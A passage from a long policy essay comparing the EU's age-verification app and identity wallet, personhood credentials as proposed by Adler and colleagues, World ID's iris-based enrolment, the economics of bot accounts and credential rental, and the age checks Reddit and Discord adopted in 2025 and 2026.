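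The nine medium risks concern cheating, stolen keys and compromised software, while both threats that involve tracking are rated low. An adult can pass a check for a child who is sitting nearby, or enrol on the child's phone and leave a full batch of statements on it. On phones without protected hardware, an attacker may be able to copy the statements. The Commission accepted this risk because excluding such phones would shut out their owners.

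Proofs may make one of these problems worse. The app deletes each plain statement after use, so a child with 30 of them runs out after 30 checks. This deletion rule applies to plain statements, so if the app can make any number of proofs from one signed statement, the child could pass checks until that statement expires. Limited-use serial numbers could restore the limit, but only if websites shared a list of them.

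### Launch first or wait

The Commission can make a reasonable case for launching with ordinary signatures and adding proofs later. Standards for proofs were unfinished when the wallet's deadline was set, and a wallet with batches already reveals less than a photograph of a passport. If someone found a flaw in Longfellow, the Commission could also switch off proofs and continue age checks with the older method. Outside experts reviewed Longfellow in 2025 and its engineers fixed the problems they found, but it is still much newer than the signatures it relies on.

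The age app supports this argument, because its first design did change. The proofs were at least several months late, but the Commission made them the required method before most countries had launched the app. Longfellow also made the change fairly easy, because issuers didn't have to change how they signed.

Critics of this approach expect the first designs to persist because of the kind of lock-in Moro describes. In September, Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) quoted digital rights groups who warned that the safeguards were not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

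A fallback can also become permanent. Websites are not allowed to reject a plain statement just because it isn't a proof, so a company that makes cheap phones can leave out proofs and its customers will still pass every check. The Commission could change this by setting a date after which plain statements no longer count, but it would then have to exclude people with old phones or find them another way to prove their age.

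The critics' argument is stronger for the identity wallet than for the age app. The wallet covers many documents from many issuers, and banks and large platforms must accept it from December 2027. If certification doesn't require proofs by then, those companies will probably build their systems around batches. Adding proofs later would mean changing 27 countries' wallets and the software of every website that accepts them.

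### Which explanation the wallet supports

The wallet counts against the argument about advertising and supports the view that standards and certification matter. Phone hardware can't be the whole reason the wallet's default remained batches. The age app also has to work on the phones people already own, and its issuers sign with ordinary ECDSA, but it moved to proofs.

| | Identity wallet | Age app |
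|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Regulation; countries must offer it | Recommendation; countries may offer it |
| What it proves | Identity and many other facts | Being over a certain age |
| Level of assurance | High | Substantial, one level lower |
| Cancelling a single credential | Expected | Optional |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Specification drafted in 2025 | Required where the phone supports them |

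The app aims for a lower level of assurance, so the European Commission could adopt Longfellow for it without waiting for the wallet's certification requirements. But the Commission also accepts that forged statements could circulate for up to three months after a theft of an issuer's key, because each one proves only a "comparatively low-stakes" fact. It could hardly accept the same risk for forged identity cards that can open bank accounts. Fear of abuse could therefore explain the difference between the app and the wallet almost as well as certification could.

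Political incentives are also a plausible explanation. The Commission wanted countries to offer age checks by the end of 2026, according to Mobile ID World's *EU Age Verification App Targets Smartphone Rollout Across Member States*. People are likely to resist an app that could record which pornography sites they visit, so privacy helped the Commission reach that goal. The Commission had less to gain from unlinkability in a wallet that people will mostly use to give their names to banks and public offices.

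The next two years could show which of these explanations is right. If the EU approves a proof system for the highest level of assurance and countries quickly adopt it, certification was probably the main obstacle. If the standards are finished and the software is free but countries keep issuing batches of credentials, they probably have too little to gain from changing. If countries use proofs for age and student discounts but refuse them for anything involving money, fear of abuse would be the better explanation.

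Somebody also needs to measure whether the wallets are unlinkable. An auditor could issue credentials to 1,000 test users, record everything the issuer sees, and have each user prove their age once at a test website. With plain copies, the auditor could match all 1,000 visits to names. If the wallets used zero-knowledge proofs and the auditor had no other clues, such as network addresses or timing, guessing would match about one visit correctly. Websites could also publish how many age checks used proofs and how many used the fallback, which would show whether the fallback is disappearing as the Commission expects.

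The EU's Court of Justice may have to decide what Article 5a(16) requires. If it ruled that the design must prevent issuers and websites from linking users, batches would not be enough, and governments would have to change their wallets even if certification was inconvenient. If it ruled that a ban on keeping records was sufficient, countries could meet their legal duty with credentials that issuers can still trace.

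## The case that AI makes personhood credentials worth deploying

The European Union is using law to create demand for private credentials. Adler and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI would create demand for personhood credentials without a law, because fake users would do so much damage that websites would have reason to pay for proof that a user is a real person. If they are right, the weak incentives that held back earlier systems are no longer an obstacle, at least for sites with a serious bot problem.

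### Cheap and convincing false users

Most online deception used to be small in scale because people had to write the posts, run the accounts and talk to the victims. Adler and colleagues expected AI to lift this limit. It makes fake users more convincing, because a model can write as if from personal experience, appear on a video call and browse a site as a customer would. It also makes them cheaper, because the price of any given level of ability keeps falling, and attackers can run open models that no company monitors.

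Even crude software could do damage. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to an American government consultation on net neutrality.

Adler and colleagues considered the other defences inadequate. Subscription fees keep out poorer people but not profitable fraudsters, and phone numbers are easy to get in bulk. Software that detects AI-written text would miss a thousand false accounts that only repost what real people wrote, and those accounts could make a fringe opinion look popular.

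They also argued for acting early, because a site that waits until bots overwhelm it will use whatever check is ready, probably one of legal identity. They cited a Chinese government proposal for a national system that would link people's online activity to their legal names. If Moro is right about lock-in, a site that has paid for identity checks will be slow to replace them, so a privacy-preserving alternative needs to exist before the emergency. But a convenient proof of personhood could also tempt sites to demand one where they now demand nothing.

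Much of what the paper predicted about AI has since happened. Models solve many CAPTCHAs, Reddit has started to check that selected accounts have a person behind them, and Cloudflare and the browser makers are designing tokens for people and their agents. But those tokens don't limit each person to one, and Reddit mainly wants to know that a person is present. These developments are good evidence of demand for some sign that a user is human, but weaker evidence of demand for a credential that each person can get only once.

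### Who would issue them, and for what

Adler and colleagues disagreed about which kind of issuer was best, and their plan allows several to coexist. A state could offer a credential to each taxpayer, a community could ask its members to vouch for newcomers, or a company could scan faces or irises.

The simplest use is to limit each person to one of something, such as a verified forum account or a free software trial. The paper also describes a use involving AI agents. Suppose a buyer on an auction site sends ten agents, each posing as a different bidder with a low offer, to convince the seller that an item is worth little. If every agent had to show its owner's pseudonym for that site, the site could see that all ten worked for one person without learning who that person was. It could also suspend the owner if an agent misbehaved.

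The table summarises the main risks the paper discusses and the safeguards it suggests.

| Risk | Example | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | About 850 million people have no official identity document | Several kinds of issuer; no credential needed for basic services |
| Less free speech | A hostile government keeps credentials from dissidents | Issuers that the government doesn't control |
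| Concentrated power | An issuer decides which sites may use its credentials | Competing issuers, audits, open code, a right to have one's data deleted |
| Attack and error | An issuer creates fake people, or a user loses a phone | Outside audits, test attacks, expiry dates and a way to recover |

Fake people created by the issuer would be especially hard to catch. Unlinkability hides which credential a visitor used, so a site couldn't tell a fake person from a real one. An auditor could compare the number of credentials with the number of enrolments, but this would help only if the enrolment records were genuine.

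Enrolling in person keeps AI out, but Tobin South, a co-author, points out in MIT News' *3 Questions* that going somewhere to enrol could be dangerous for some people, depending on where they live. Having several issuers would help them only if at least one offered a safer way to enrol.

To get adoption started, the paper recommends that governments subsidise enrolment and accept the credentials in public consultations. It also suggests that phone makers preinstall wallets, and that sites that now ask for identity documents but don't need to know a user's name let people present a personhood credential instead.

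### When requiring a credential pays

A site gains from requiring a credential only if bots are costly enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a site has 900,000 real sign-ups worth $2 each and 100,000 bots that cost it $0.50 each.

1. Without the requirement, the site makes 900,000 × $2 − 100,000 × $0.50 = $1,750,000.
2. With the requirement, it loses the bots but also everyone who has no credential. If a share h of real people hold one, it makes $1,800,000 × h.
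3. The two are equal when h = 1,750,000 / 1,800,000, or 97.2%.

The requirement therefore pays only if at least 97.2% of people hold the credential. Now suppose that AI brings 900,000 bots, and that each costs the site $1. The site makes only $900,000 without the requirement, so the threshold falls to 50%. In general,

threshold = 1 − (total cost of bots / total value of real users)

This supports the direction of Adler and colleagues' argument, since more bots and more harmful bots both lower the threshold. But 50% is still a very high threshold for a new credential, even though the example makes three assumptions in the credential's favour: integration is free, everyone who has a credential is willing to use it, and no bot gets one. If only 1% of a site's users held the credential, bots would have to destroy 99% of the value of its real users before a blanket requirement was worthwhile.

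Some sites may also lose less to bots than their users do. Adler and colleagues mention speculation that platforms tolerate false accounts because these accounts raise user counts, which helps sell advertising. Such a site might lose almost nothing to bots until advertisers noticed.

A site can lower the threshold by asking only suspicious visitors for a credential. In the first example, suppose its software flags 90,000 of the bots and, by mistake, 60,000 real people. Blocking the bots saves $45,000, and the site loses $2 for each flagged person without a credential, so it breaks even if 22,500 of them have none. The other 37,500 must have one, so the threshold falls from 97.2% of everyone to 62.5% of the flagged people. Reddit likewise checks only selected accounts.

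The adoption threshold is very low when a site has more customers than it can serve. If 100,000 fans want 10,000 concert tickets, the organiser can reserve 1,000 tickets for verified humans and still sell them all, as long as 1% of the fans have the credential. This makes ticket sales one of the more promising early uses. The band Thirty Seconds to Mars has agreed to reserve some tickets on its 2027 tour for humans verified with a credential called World ID.

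### What an optional credential can do

Adler and colleagues think that optional credentials are less likely to exclude people. But an optional credential doesn't keep bots out, because a bot operator can register without one, just as an honest person who has never heard of it would.

A personhood credential can earn its holders extra trust. Adler and colleagues cite an economic argument that when honest parties can easily prove their quality, those with something good to show will show it, so everyone else starts to look suspicious. They apply this to AI agents, and expect that people would come to distrust an agent whose owner doesn't verify it.

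An unverified account is more suspicious when more people hold the credential. On the site with 900,000 people and 100,000 bots, 10% of all accounts are bots. If 2% of the people verify themselves, bots make up 10.2% of the remaining accounts, so other users learn almost nothing from a missing credential. If 90% verify themselves, bots make up about 53% of the rest. An honest person then has little real choice about getting the credential, because other users have good reason to treat anyone without one as a probable bot.

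When few people have credentials, the benefit goes to those who want to deal only with verified users. Someone on a dating app might limit their search to 2% of profiles if all of those belonged to real people. But the site would have as many bots as before.

### How World ID checks that someone is new

World ID is the largest attempt at a personhood credential. The project was originally called Worldcoin, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded it and Tools for Humanity, the company that develops it. Several people who worked at OpenAI co-wrote the 2024 paper. The paper thanks a Tools for Humanity employee for explaining how such systems work, but says that it doesn't endorse World ID.

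The project relies on the Orb, a scanner about the size of a football. Enrolment works roughly as follows, according to World's white paper and the company's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*:

1. An app on the person's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key.
2. The Orb photographs the person's face and eyes, checks that they are a real human, and turns the pattern of the irises into a string of bits called an iris code.
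3. The system compares this code with the codes of everyone who has enrolled before.
4. If it finds no match, it adds the person's public key to a list on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger.
5. The Orb encrypts the images, sends them to the phone and deletes its own copies.

The comparison in step 3 is hard to do privately. A website can store a hash of a password because the user types exactly the same password each time. Two scans of one eye never give the same code, so the system has to count how many bits differ. Codes from the same eye differ in relatively few bits, while codes from different eyes differ in about half.

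World uses multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a result together without seeing each other's data. For example, a computer can store the number 7 by giving two organisations the random digits 3 and 9, and a third the digit 5. The digits add up to 17, which ends in 7, but each one alone looks random. To store the number 4, the computer hands out 8, 1 and 5. Each organisation then adds its own two digits, giving 11, 10 and 10. These total 31, which has the same last digit as 7 + 4, although none of the organisations saw the 7 or the 4. Comparing iris codes also requires multiplication, which takes much more work because the organisations have to exchange messages.

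World runs the comparisons on graphics processors at up to 50 million a second, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). At that rate, checking a newcomer against 18 million enrolled people would take about a third of a second. Checking against a billion, which is World's goal, would take 20 seconds, so the same machines could admit only 4,320 people a day.

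Accuracy also has to improve as enrollment grows. If, hypothetically, one comparison in a billion produced a false match, a newcomer would have about a 1.8% chance of being refused with 18 million people enrolled, and about a 63% chance with a billion.

### What World stores

The images and a copy of the iris code stay on the user's phone, under a policy World calls Personal Custody. The phone can later compare a new selfie with the enrolment image, which makes it harder to use a World ID on someone else's phone. The company told Fortune (2025) that it stores no personal information or biometric data itself.

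But to recognise a returning eye, a system has to keep data derived from it. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that the software company Nethermind stores the anonymised iris data. Nethermind runs the comparisons with universities in Germany, South Korea and the United States, and neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation, the project's non-profit arm, runs any of the computers. One government would struggle to order all these organisations to cooperate, but people's iris codes are protected only as long as too few of the organisations pool their data to reconstruct them. This guarantee is weaker than the one Chaum wanted for pseudonyms, which was meant to hold even if everyone colluded.

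World ID gives stronger protection when someone presents it to a website. The phone makes a zero-knowledge proof that it has the secret key for one of the public keys on the list, without showing which one. The proof uses a tree of hashes, which a computer builds by hashing the public keys in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one number remains. To prove that a key is among 18 million, the phone needs about 25 hashes, one for each level of the tree.

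The phone also sends a "nullifier", a service-specific pseudonym that it computes from the secret key. Even if World knew which eye was linked to each public key, it couldn't compute the nullifiers, because the secret key stays on the phone.

Privacy is weaker when the phone fetches the 25 hashes, because it has to request them from an indexing service, and the request reveals which entry on the list it wants to prove. World acknowledges that users have to trust this service and says it is exploring ways to decentralise it. An operator that compared request times with a website's logs might be able to link a request to a visit, as with tokens that a browser fetches at the last moment.

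In April 2026, World announced a new version with key recovery, support for several devices, and single-use nullifiers. Key recovery could remove one of the old burdens on users, but World didn't explain in the announcement how the design keeps people from escaping bans by replacing their keys.

### Eighteen million people and few known uses

World had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 (Adler and colleagues), 10 million in January 2025 (Biometric Update, *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*) and 17.9 million by April 2026 (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). All three figures come from the company. Growth since January 2025 has averaged about half a million people a month, and at that rate World would need more than 150 years to reach a billion.

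Some larger totals include people the Orb never scanned. In April 2025, World had 26.1 million IDs but only 12.35 million verified people (Protos, *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*). The app is available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

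Adoption is also low in North America, where many of the likely customers are. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 1.1 million users are there, well under 1% of the population. An American website that required every visitor to have a World ID would therefore lose almost all of them.

World says people have used World ID more than 450 million times, or about 25 times per verified person. It doesn't say how many of these uses were at outside services rather than in its own app, for example to claim its cryptocurrency. The table lists the best-known outside uses, none of which has a published number of users.

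| Service | What World ID is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Showing that a caller is not a deepfake | On sale to business customers since October 2026 |
| Tinder | An optional "verified human" badge | Live in selected markets, including Japan and the United States |
| Vercel, a platform for developers | Making sure a human approves an AI agent's action | Live since April 2026 |
| Docusign | Showing that a human signed a document | Announced in April 2026 |
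| Okta, a login company | Showing that a human stands behind an AI agent | Planned; waiting list in April 2026 |
| Banks | Protection against fraud | No bank named as a customer |

Tinder is the clearest test of the optional badge, but World offered people who connected their accounts five free Boosts, which are normally paid and move a profile to the top of local results. The Boosts give people a reason to enrol that has nothing to do with bots, so even a large number of badges wouldn't show how much daters value proof of humanity.

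Zoom's version compares the Orb's image with a new selfie and video from the call. According to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026), one check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. Someone who took over the account during that time might still show the badge, unless Zoom repeats the comparison.

The incentive argument is much stronger for Zoom than for an ordinary website. World's advertising cites the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call in which everyone else was a deepfake. Preventing one such loss could pay for a lot of checks. An employer also doesn't have to wait for people to adopt the credential, because it can put an Orb in the office and ask everyone to enrol.

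However, Zoom's customers are paying for identification rather than anonymity. A company that fears a deepfake of its finance director wants to know that the caller is the finance director, and World advertises the product as confirming that the caller is the person the others expect. Success on Zoom would show that companies will pay to prevent impersonation, but it would be weak evidence that a forum will pay for unlinkable proof that a stranger is human.

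The first customers are also not fully independent of World. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, describes Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck as adopting the technology, while Torpey reports that World calls them "design partners". Bain Capital's cryptocurrency arm and another design partner, Pantera Capital, had bought World's currency, WLD, so they stand to gain if the product looks successful.

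Banks face a further obstacle because they have to know their customers' names, not only that they are human. In 2026, the World Foundation asked American regulators to let issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) use zero-knowledge proofs when identifying customers. If regulators agreed, this would lower the certification barrier for others besides World.

### Paying people to enrol

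World dealt with the coordination problem by paying users. When it launched in the United States, people who had registered in advance received 150 WLD, worth about $150 at the time, according to Blockworks. The World Foundation also pays Orb operators and Tools for Humanity partly in WLD, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol*.

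This method depends on the price of the currency, WLD, which has fallen about 95% from its peak. World raised $135 million by selling WLD in May 2025 and $52.5 million in July 2026. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) says the buyers in the second sale can't resell their WLD for 12 months. In June 2026, Tools for Humanity announced layoffs and a new plan to charge the companies that check World IDs, while keeping the service free for users. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* says the project has struggled to show it can earn revenue.

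Payment has also caused legal trouble. The table combines reports by Torpey, Fortune and Biometric Update. It records what authorities did, though some governments have since lifted their restrictions. A dash means the reports include no finding.

| Place | Action | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Blocked the project in March 2024 | – |
| Portugal | Ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024 | – |
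| Hong Kong | Privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024 | Collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" |
| Kenya | High Court ordered it to delete biometric data in May 2025 | It obtained consent by offering WLD |
| Indonesia | Suspended it in May 2025 | – |
| Philippines | Privacy commission ordered it to stop in October 2025 | Token rewards were "undue influence", so consent was invalid |
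| Germany | Investigated it; World paused operations in mid-2025 | – |
| Argentina | Opened an investigation by June 2025 | – |
| Brazil and South Korea | Ban or other enforcement by April 2026 | – |

World's main defence is technical. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that users don't have to give anyone their photographs and that outsiders can audit the code. Both claims could be true, but neither they nor a better zero-knowledge proof would address the three findings in the table. The Kenyan and Philippine rulings concern how World persuaded people to enrol, and the Hong Kong order concerns whether it needed iris scans at all.

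These rulings matter to other issuers because paying one side of a market is the usual way to get it started, and under the rulings in Kenya and the Philippines, payment invalidated people's consent to a biometric scan. Putting Orbs in offices may raise a similar question, since employees could find it hard to refuse a scan that their employer wants. Germany and South Korea, two of the five countries where Tools for Humanity now plans to concentrate, have taken action against it.

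### Other ways to establish that someone is new

A personhood issuer doesn't have to scan anyone's eyes. The table compares World with the main alternatives. The figures for Proof of Humanity and Idena, which Adler and colleagues collected, date from 2022.

| Route | How it prevents a second enrolment | Known adoption | Old barrier it removes | Main barrier left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World ID | Compares irises | About 18 million people | States don't have to issue anything | People have to reach an Orb; regulators may object |
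| Government documents | Allows one credential per official record | No figure for personhood credentials | People already hold the documents | Certification and trust in the state |
| Social vouching, as in Proof of Humanity | Members vouch for newcomers | About 17,000 people | No state or special scanner needed | Most people don't know a member |
| Simultaneous online tests, as in Idena | Everyone takes a test at the same time | Several thousand people | No documents or biometrics needed | Participants have to keep returning |
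| In-person events | Everyone attends at the same time | No figure | No documents or biometrics needed | Participants have to travel and keep returning |

Vouching and simultaneous events collect much less sensitive data than World does, but they ask more of their users. Events rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once, so they have to happen in every town at the same time. Even then, an organiser in one town could invent attendees. Online tests avoid the travel, but they would be worthless if AI could pass them. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that even when Idena's participants were human, hidden groups soon formed, most of them run by "puppeteers". None of these systems gave large websites a reason to accept them, and a few thousand members would be far below the thresholds in the earlier example.

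Credentials based on government documents have the best chance of reaching those thresholds. Many people already have a passport or driving licence, so an issuer wouldn't need to pay them or build a network of scanners. For that reason, Adler and colleagues recommend building on these documents. Systems like Longfellow can already prove facts from an ordinary digital licence without revealing the licence.

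But an ordinary licence doesn't contain the secret key that private pseudonyms need. The licensing office would have to sign such a key without seeing it, and make sure each driver has only one at a time. That would mean changing how it issues licences, which Longfellow's designers wanted to avoid.

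## The case that they will be rented out or replaced by ordinary identity checks

Suppose a licensing office gave every driver exactly one personhood credential. The driver's cousin, a stranger who had rented the credential, or an AI agent could still present it to a site. Sceptics expect a good share of credentials to be used this way. They also expect most websites never to ask for one, because the checks that sites already run suit them better.

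### When verified accounts are worth money

The best record of how this can happen comes from Idena, the network that tested all its members at the same time. It paid rewards to verified accounts, which made other people's accounts worth controlling. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024), a summary of the study by Ohlhaver and colleagues, reports that by May 2022 just 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and took almost half of the rewards. They were less than 0.6% of the separate entities on the network, and three of them held about 19% of the accounts.

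Idena's members had to keep proving that they were unique, much like the periodic renewal that Adler and colleagues recommend to counter the sale of credentials. The puppeteers got around this by bringing people back for each test. These people were paid "at best", which leaves open that some got nothing. A website also can't tell someone who willingly lends a credential from someone whose employer or partner has demanded access. Renewal probably makes renting more expensive, but it didn't stop it at Idena.

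World ID has had a resale market too. In 2023, when the project had about 1.7 million sign-ups, Gizmodo relayed a report from BlockBeats, a Chinese blockchain outlet, that people in China were buying iris data from people in Cambodia and Kenya for as little as $30. The company replied that sellers were passing on verified World IDs, not iris scans. That is worse for a website, because someone who buys a working World ID can pass its check. Biometric Update reported that the company had detected several hundred cases of fraud. That would be well under 0.1% of its users, but the count may miss sales, because a satisfied buyer and seller have no reason to report one.

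World had no Orbs in mainland China, so some of the buyers may have wanted the free cryptocurrency rather than accounts for bots. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports that the blockchain investigator known as ZachXBT alleged in 2026 that a black market in verified accounts still existed. This is one critic's accusation, and it doesn't include a price for the accounts.

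### The price of 10,000 accounts

No scheme will stop every sale of credentials, so it is more useful to compare schemes by the price. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes measuring a system by the price of a person's second, third and hundredth account. Ideally, the first account would be free and nobody could get another.

The same measure works for the check most platforms use now, a code sent by text message. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for anyone who pays. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of their prices for more than 500 platforms. Between July 2024 and July 2025, one verification cost an average of 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

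Some of these purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from whether the vendor used real SIM cards or virtual numbers, which many platforms now block.

| What the attacker buys | Price per account | 10,000 accounts on one site |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message checks for Meta, all successful | $0.08 | $800 |
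| The same, if 21% succeed and failures cost full price | $0.38 | $3,800 |
| Text-message checks for WhatsApp | $1.02 | $10,200 |
| Ready-made Gmail accounts | $1.37 | $13,700 |
| World IDs at the lowest price reported in 2023 | $30 | $300,000 |

The Gmail price is the lowest from one of the shops that DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes. The table's figures depend on three assumptions: bulk orders don't change the price, the site allows one account per credential, and the buyer of a World ID keeps control of it. On those assumptions, the credentials cost about 80 to 375 times as much as the Meta accounts.

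That ratio overstates the credential's advantage, because a text-message check buys one account on one platform, while a credential can open an account at every site that accepts it. An attacker who used each $30 credential at 100 sites would pay 30 cents per account. At 300 sites, the price would fall to 10 cents, the same as for X today. Vendors of text-message checks already spread their costs this way, since one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms.

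Renting could be cheaper still. A person who never intends to join a particular forum loses nothing there by letting a stranger register in their place. If 10,000 people would do it for 50 cents each, the accounts would cost $5,000 plus the expense of finding those people. Nobody knows whether 50 cents is realistic, because no large forum requires such a credential yet, so there is no market for renting them.

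The attacker's real difficulty begins when the site bans people. Suppose a site catches half of the false accounts each week, and the attacker wants to keep 10,000 running for a year:

10,000 + 52 × 5,000 = 270,000 accounts

An attacker who needs 270,000 accounts would pay $21,600 at 8 cents each and $8.1 million at $30 each. Even at the hypothetical rent of 50 cents, the total would be $135,000, and the attacker would have to replace every banned credential with one from another person. The 270,000 people needed are 1.5% of everyone World has verified, and finding more people is much harder than ordering more cards for a SIM farm. This all depends on bans lasting, which they won't if holders can easily get a new secret key.

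The Cambridge prices also suggest that renters would look for credentials in countries where checks are cheap. A check costs $4.93 on average in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID, but 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain. Strict rules in one country therefore raise prices there, but an attacker can register a Facebook account in a cheap country and use it to post about another country's election. Likewise, if a site accepted credentials from ten issuers, attackers could rent whichever issuer's credentials were easiest to get.

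### Harms that need many accounts and harms that need one

So the defenders' reply to the rental argument is good, within limits. A credential only has to cost more to rent than the abuse earns. A spammer who makes $1 from each account before losing it will pay 8 cents but not $30. But $30 won't deter a thief who hopes to make $25 million from one video call.

| Harm | Accounts needed | Does a limit of one account per person help? |
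|---|---|---|
| Faking a popular movement | Thousands | Yes |
| Taking a free trial again and again | Many, one after another | Yes, if people can't replace their keys |
| Returning after a ban | Many, one after another | Yes, on the same condition |
| Collecting a payment meant for each person | Thousands | Only if renting costs more than the payment |
| Impersonating a known person | One | No |
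| A single large fraud | One | No |
| A real member posting AI-written text | One | No |

Idena belongs in the fourth row because its accounts earned money for whoever controlled them. Any scheme that pays each verified human or gives each one a valuable vote creates the same conditions.

The credential is most clearly unsuited to preventing impersonation, because the victim, like Zoom's customers, needs to know who is calling. An impostor can present their own genuine credential, and a "verified human" badge might make the lie more convincing.

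Similarly, a romance fraudster who works on one victim at a time needs only one account and isn't hurt much by losing it. The unlinkability that protects honest daters also prevents the police from getting a name from the credential afterwards.

### Accounts handed to an AI agent

Holders can also give their account to an AI agent instead of renting it to another person, and still be the only person behind it. *Clear Human Web* acknowledges this in its own design, where a token shows that a person vouches for the visiting browser or other program, whether that person is reading the page or has handed the program over to software. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that passwords have the same limitation, since automated programs can also use valid login details.

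Whether this counts as abuse depends on the site. A ticket seller may not care if an agent buys the tickets, as long as each person gets no more than two. Members of a bereavement group would probably care a great deal if someone comforting them was a language model.

Reddit has already more or less accepted that people will post AI-written text from their accounts. PPC Land reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, declined to act against such text across the site and said he wanted to make sure that a human account was behind it. A personhood credential would serve that aim well. But if a million members each let an agent post 200 comments a day, the site would receive 200 million comments a day without anyone breaking the limit of one account. Rate-limited tokens could reduce that number, but they couldn't distinguish the comments people wrote from those their agents wrote.

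### What platforms chose in 2025 and 2026

The other sceptical argument is that sites will choose linkable identity checks even when private ones are available. Platforms have faced both bots and new age-check laws over the past two years, so their choices are a fair test of this argument. Reddit and Discord have described theirs in some detail.

Reddit began by checking accounts that behaved like bots. In March 2026, it said it was considering passkeys, third-party biometric services such as World ID, and government documents. It called government documents the least private option and said it would use them only where the law required, as in Britain and Australia. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID. A passkey is a login key that a phone or computer uses after its owner touches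 a sensor or looks at the camera. This reveals almost nothing about the person, but it doesn't limit how many accounts one person can have, because Reddit can't tell whether ten passkeys belong to ten people or one.

Reddit has since moved towards knowing more about each account. McKay (2026), in *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*, reports that Huffman announced in October that the site would become a "primarily logged-in experience". He said that most unauthorised copying of Reddit's data came through logged-out browsing, and that untargeted adverts were a waste of space. App users and logged-in visitors bring in more than 80% of the site's income. On 7 December, Reddit extended worldwide a model that guesses which accounts belong to teenagers. GeekRadar's *Reddit expands teen restrictions worldwide* (2026) says that the guess can draw on the account's age, email address and activity.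 Bell (2026), in *Reddit is expanding age verification and working on parental controls*, reports that the company said this step would help it move to logged-in access only.

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, reached a similar outcome after a public dispute. In February 2026, it announced that all users would have to verify their age from March. Users objected to face scans and document uploads, especially because a 2025 breach at its customer service had affected 70,000 of them, PocketGamer.biz reports. Discord postponed the plan and tightened its rules for companies that estimate age from faces, which must now do all the processing on the user's device. In a statement quoted by EFF (2026), Discord said that one early partner, Persona, "did not meet that bar".

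Discord asks fewer than 10% of users for anything in the version it launched in September. It estimates everyone else's age group from signals such as how long an account has existed and which groups it has joined, and says it doesn't read messages for this purpose. Users it can't place in an age group, or places in the wrong one, can choose from options that depend on their region and device.

| Check | Where platforms use it | What it shows | Who else learns something |
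|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | Most large platforms | Control of a phone number | The platform, which gets the number |
| Account history | Discord, Reddit | A probable age group | The platform, which already has the history |
| Passkey or Face ID | Reddit, for suspected bots | Someone handled a device | Almost nobody |
| Face estimate on the device | Discord | A probable age group | Nobody, if the image stays there |
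| Credit card | Discord | An adult owns the card | The payment company, which keeps four digits |
| Age range from an app store | Discord | An age group | Apple or Google |
| Passport in Google Wallet | Discord | An age group and the issuing country | Discord says the passport details stay in the wallet |
| Document scan and selfie | Discord; Reddit where the law requires documents | Age, from an official record | The checking company, until it deletes the images |

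The sceptics are right that neither company has made an unlinkable credential its main check, but they were too pessimistic about what would replace it. Document scans have become the last resort, partly because users hate them, and Discord lost half a year because it seemed to require them.

ID scans might not have kept out more bots anyway. According to NASCUS's *Dark Web Identity Trading in Cheap ‘Full Identity Packs’ Undermine Biometric Security* (2026), criminals can buy a high-resolution scan of someone's ID with a matching selfie for the price of a takeaway meal, and can use software to imitate a camera when a site asks for live video. If a pack costs $15, which is only a guess, 10,000 would cost $150,000. That is half the price of the World IDs in the earlier comparison, and the people whose documents were stolen are billed for any fraud.

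The main competitor to these credentials is account history. It requires no effort from the user, the platform has already collected it, and no other organisation has to adopt anything, so it avoids every obstacle that stopped U-Prove and CardSpace. But it only works on people the platform can follow over time. Discord leaves a new account "unconfirmed" until it has enough information, so someone who regularly opens new accounts to protect their privacy will keep facing checks that long-standing members never see.

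Discord could still add an unlinkable credential, which would be a better option, while keeping the seven methods it offers now. It already accepts a passport held in a digital wallet and a reusable "AgeKey" that works at several services. The credential might attract few users, but it would be available to those who wanted it.

### Questions a proof can't refuse

Civil-liberties groups worry about the opposite outcome, that unlinkable credentials will succeed and sites everywhere will begin to ask for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued in July 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs don't stop a site from asking for information it doesn't need, or from asking repeatedly. They also don't erase the profiles that data brokers already hold. Someone who used to show an identity card two or three times a week might have to prove their age to several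 websites and apps every day.

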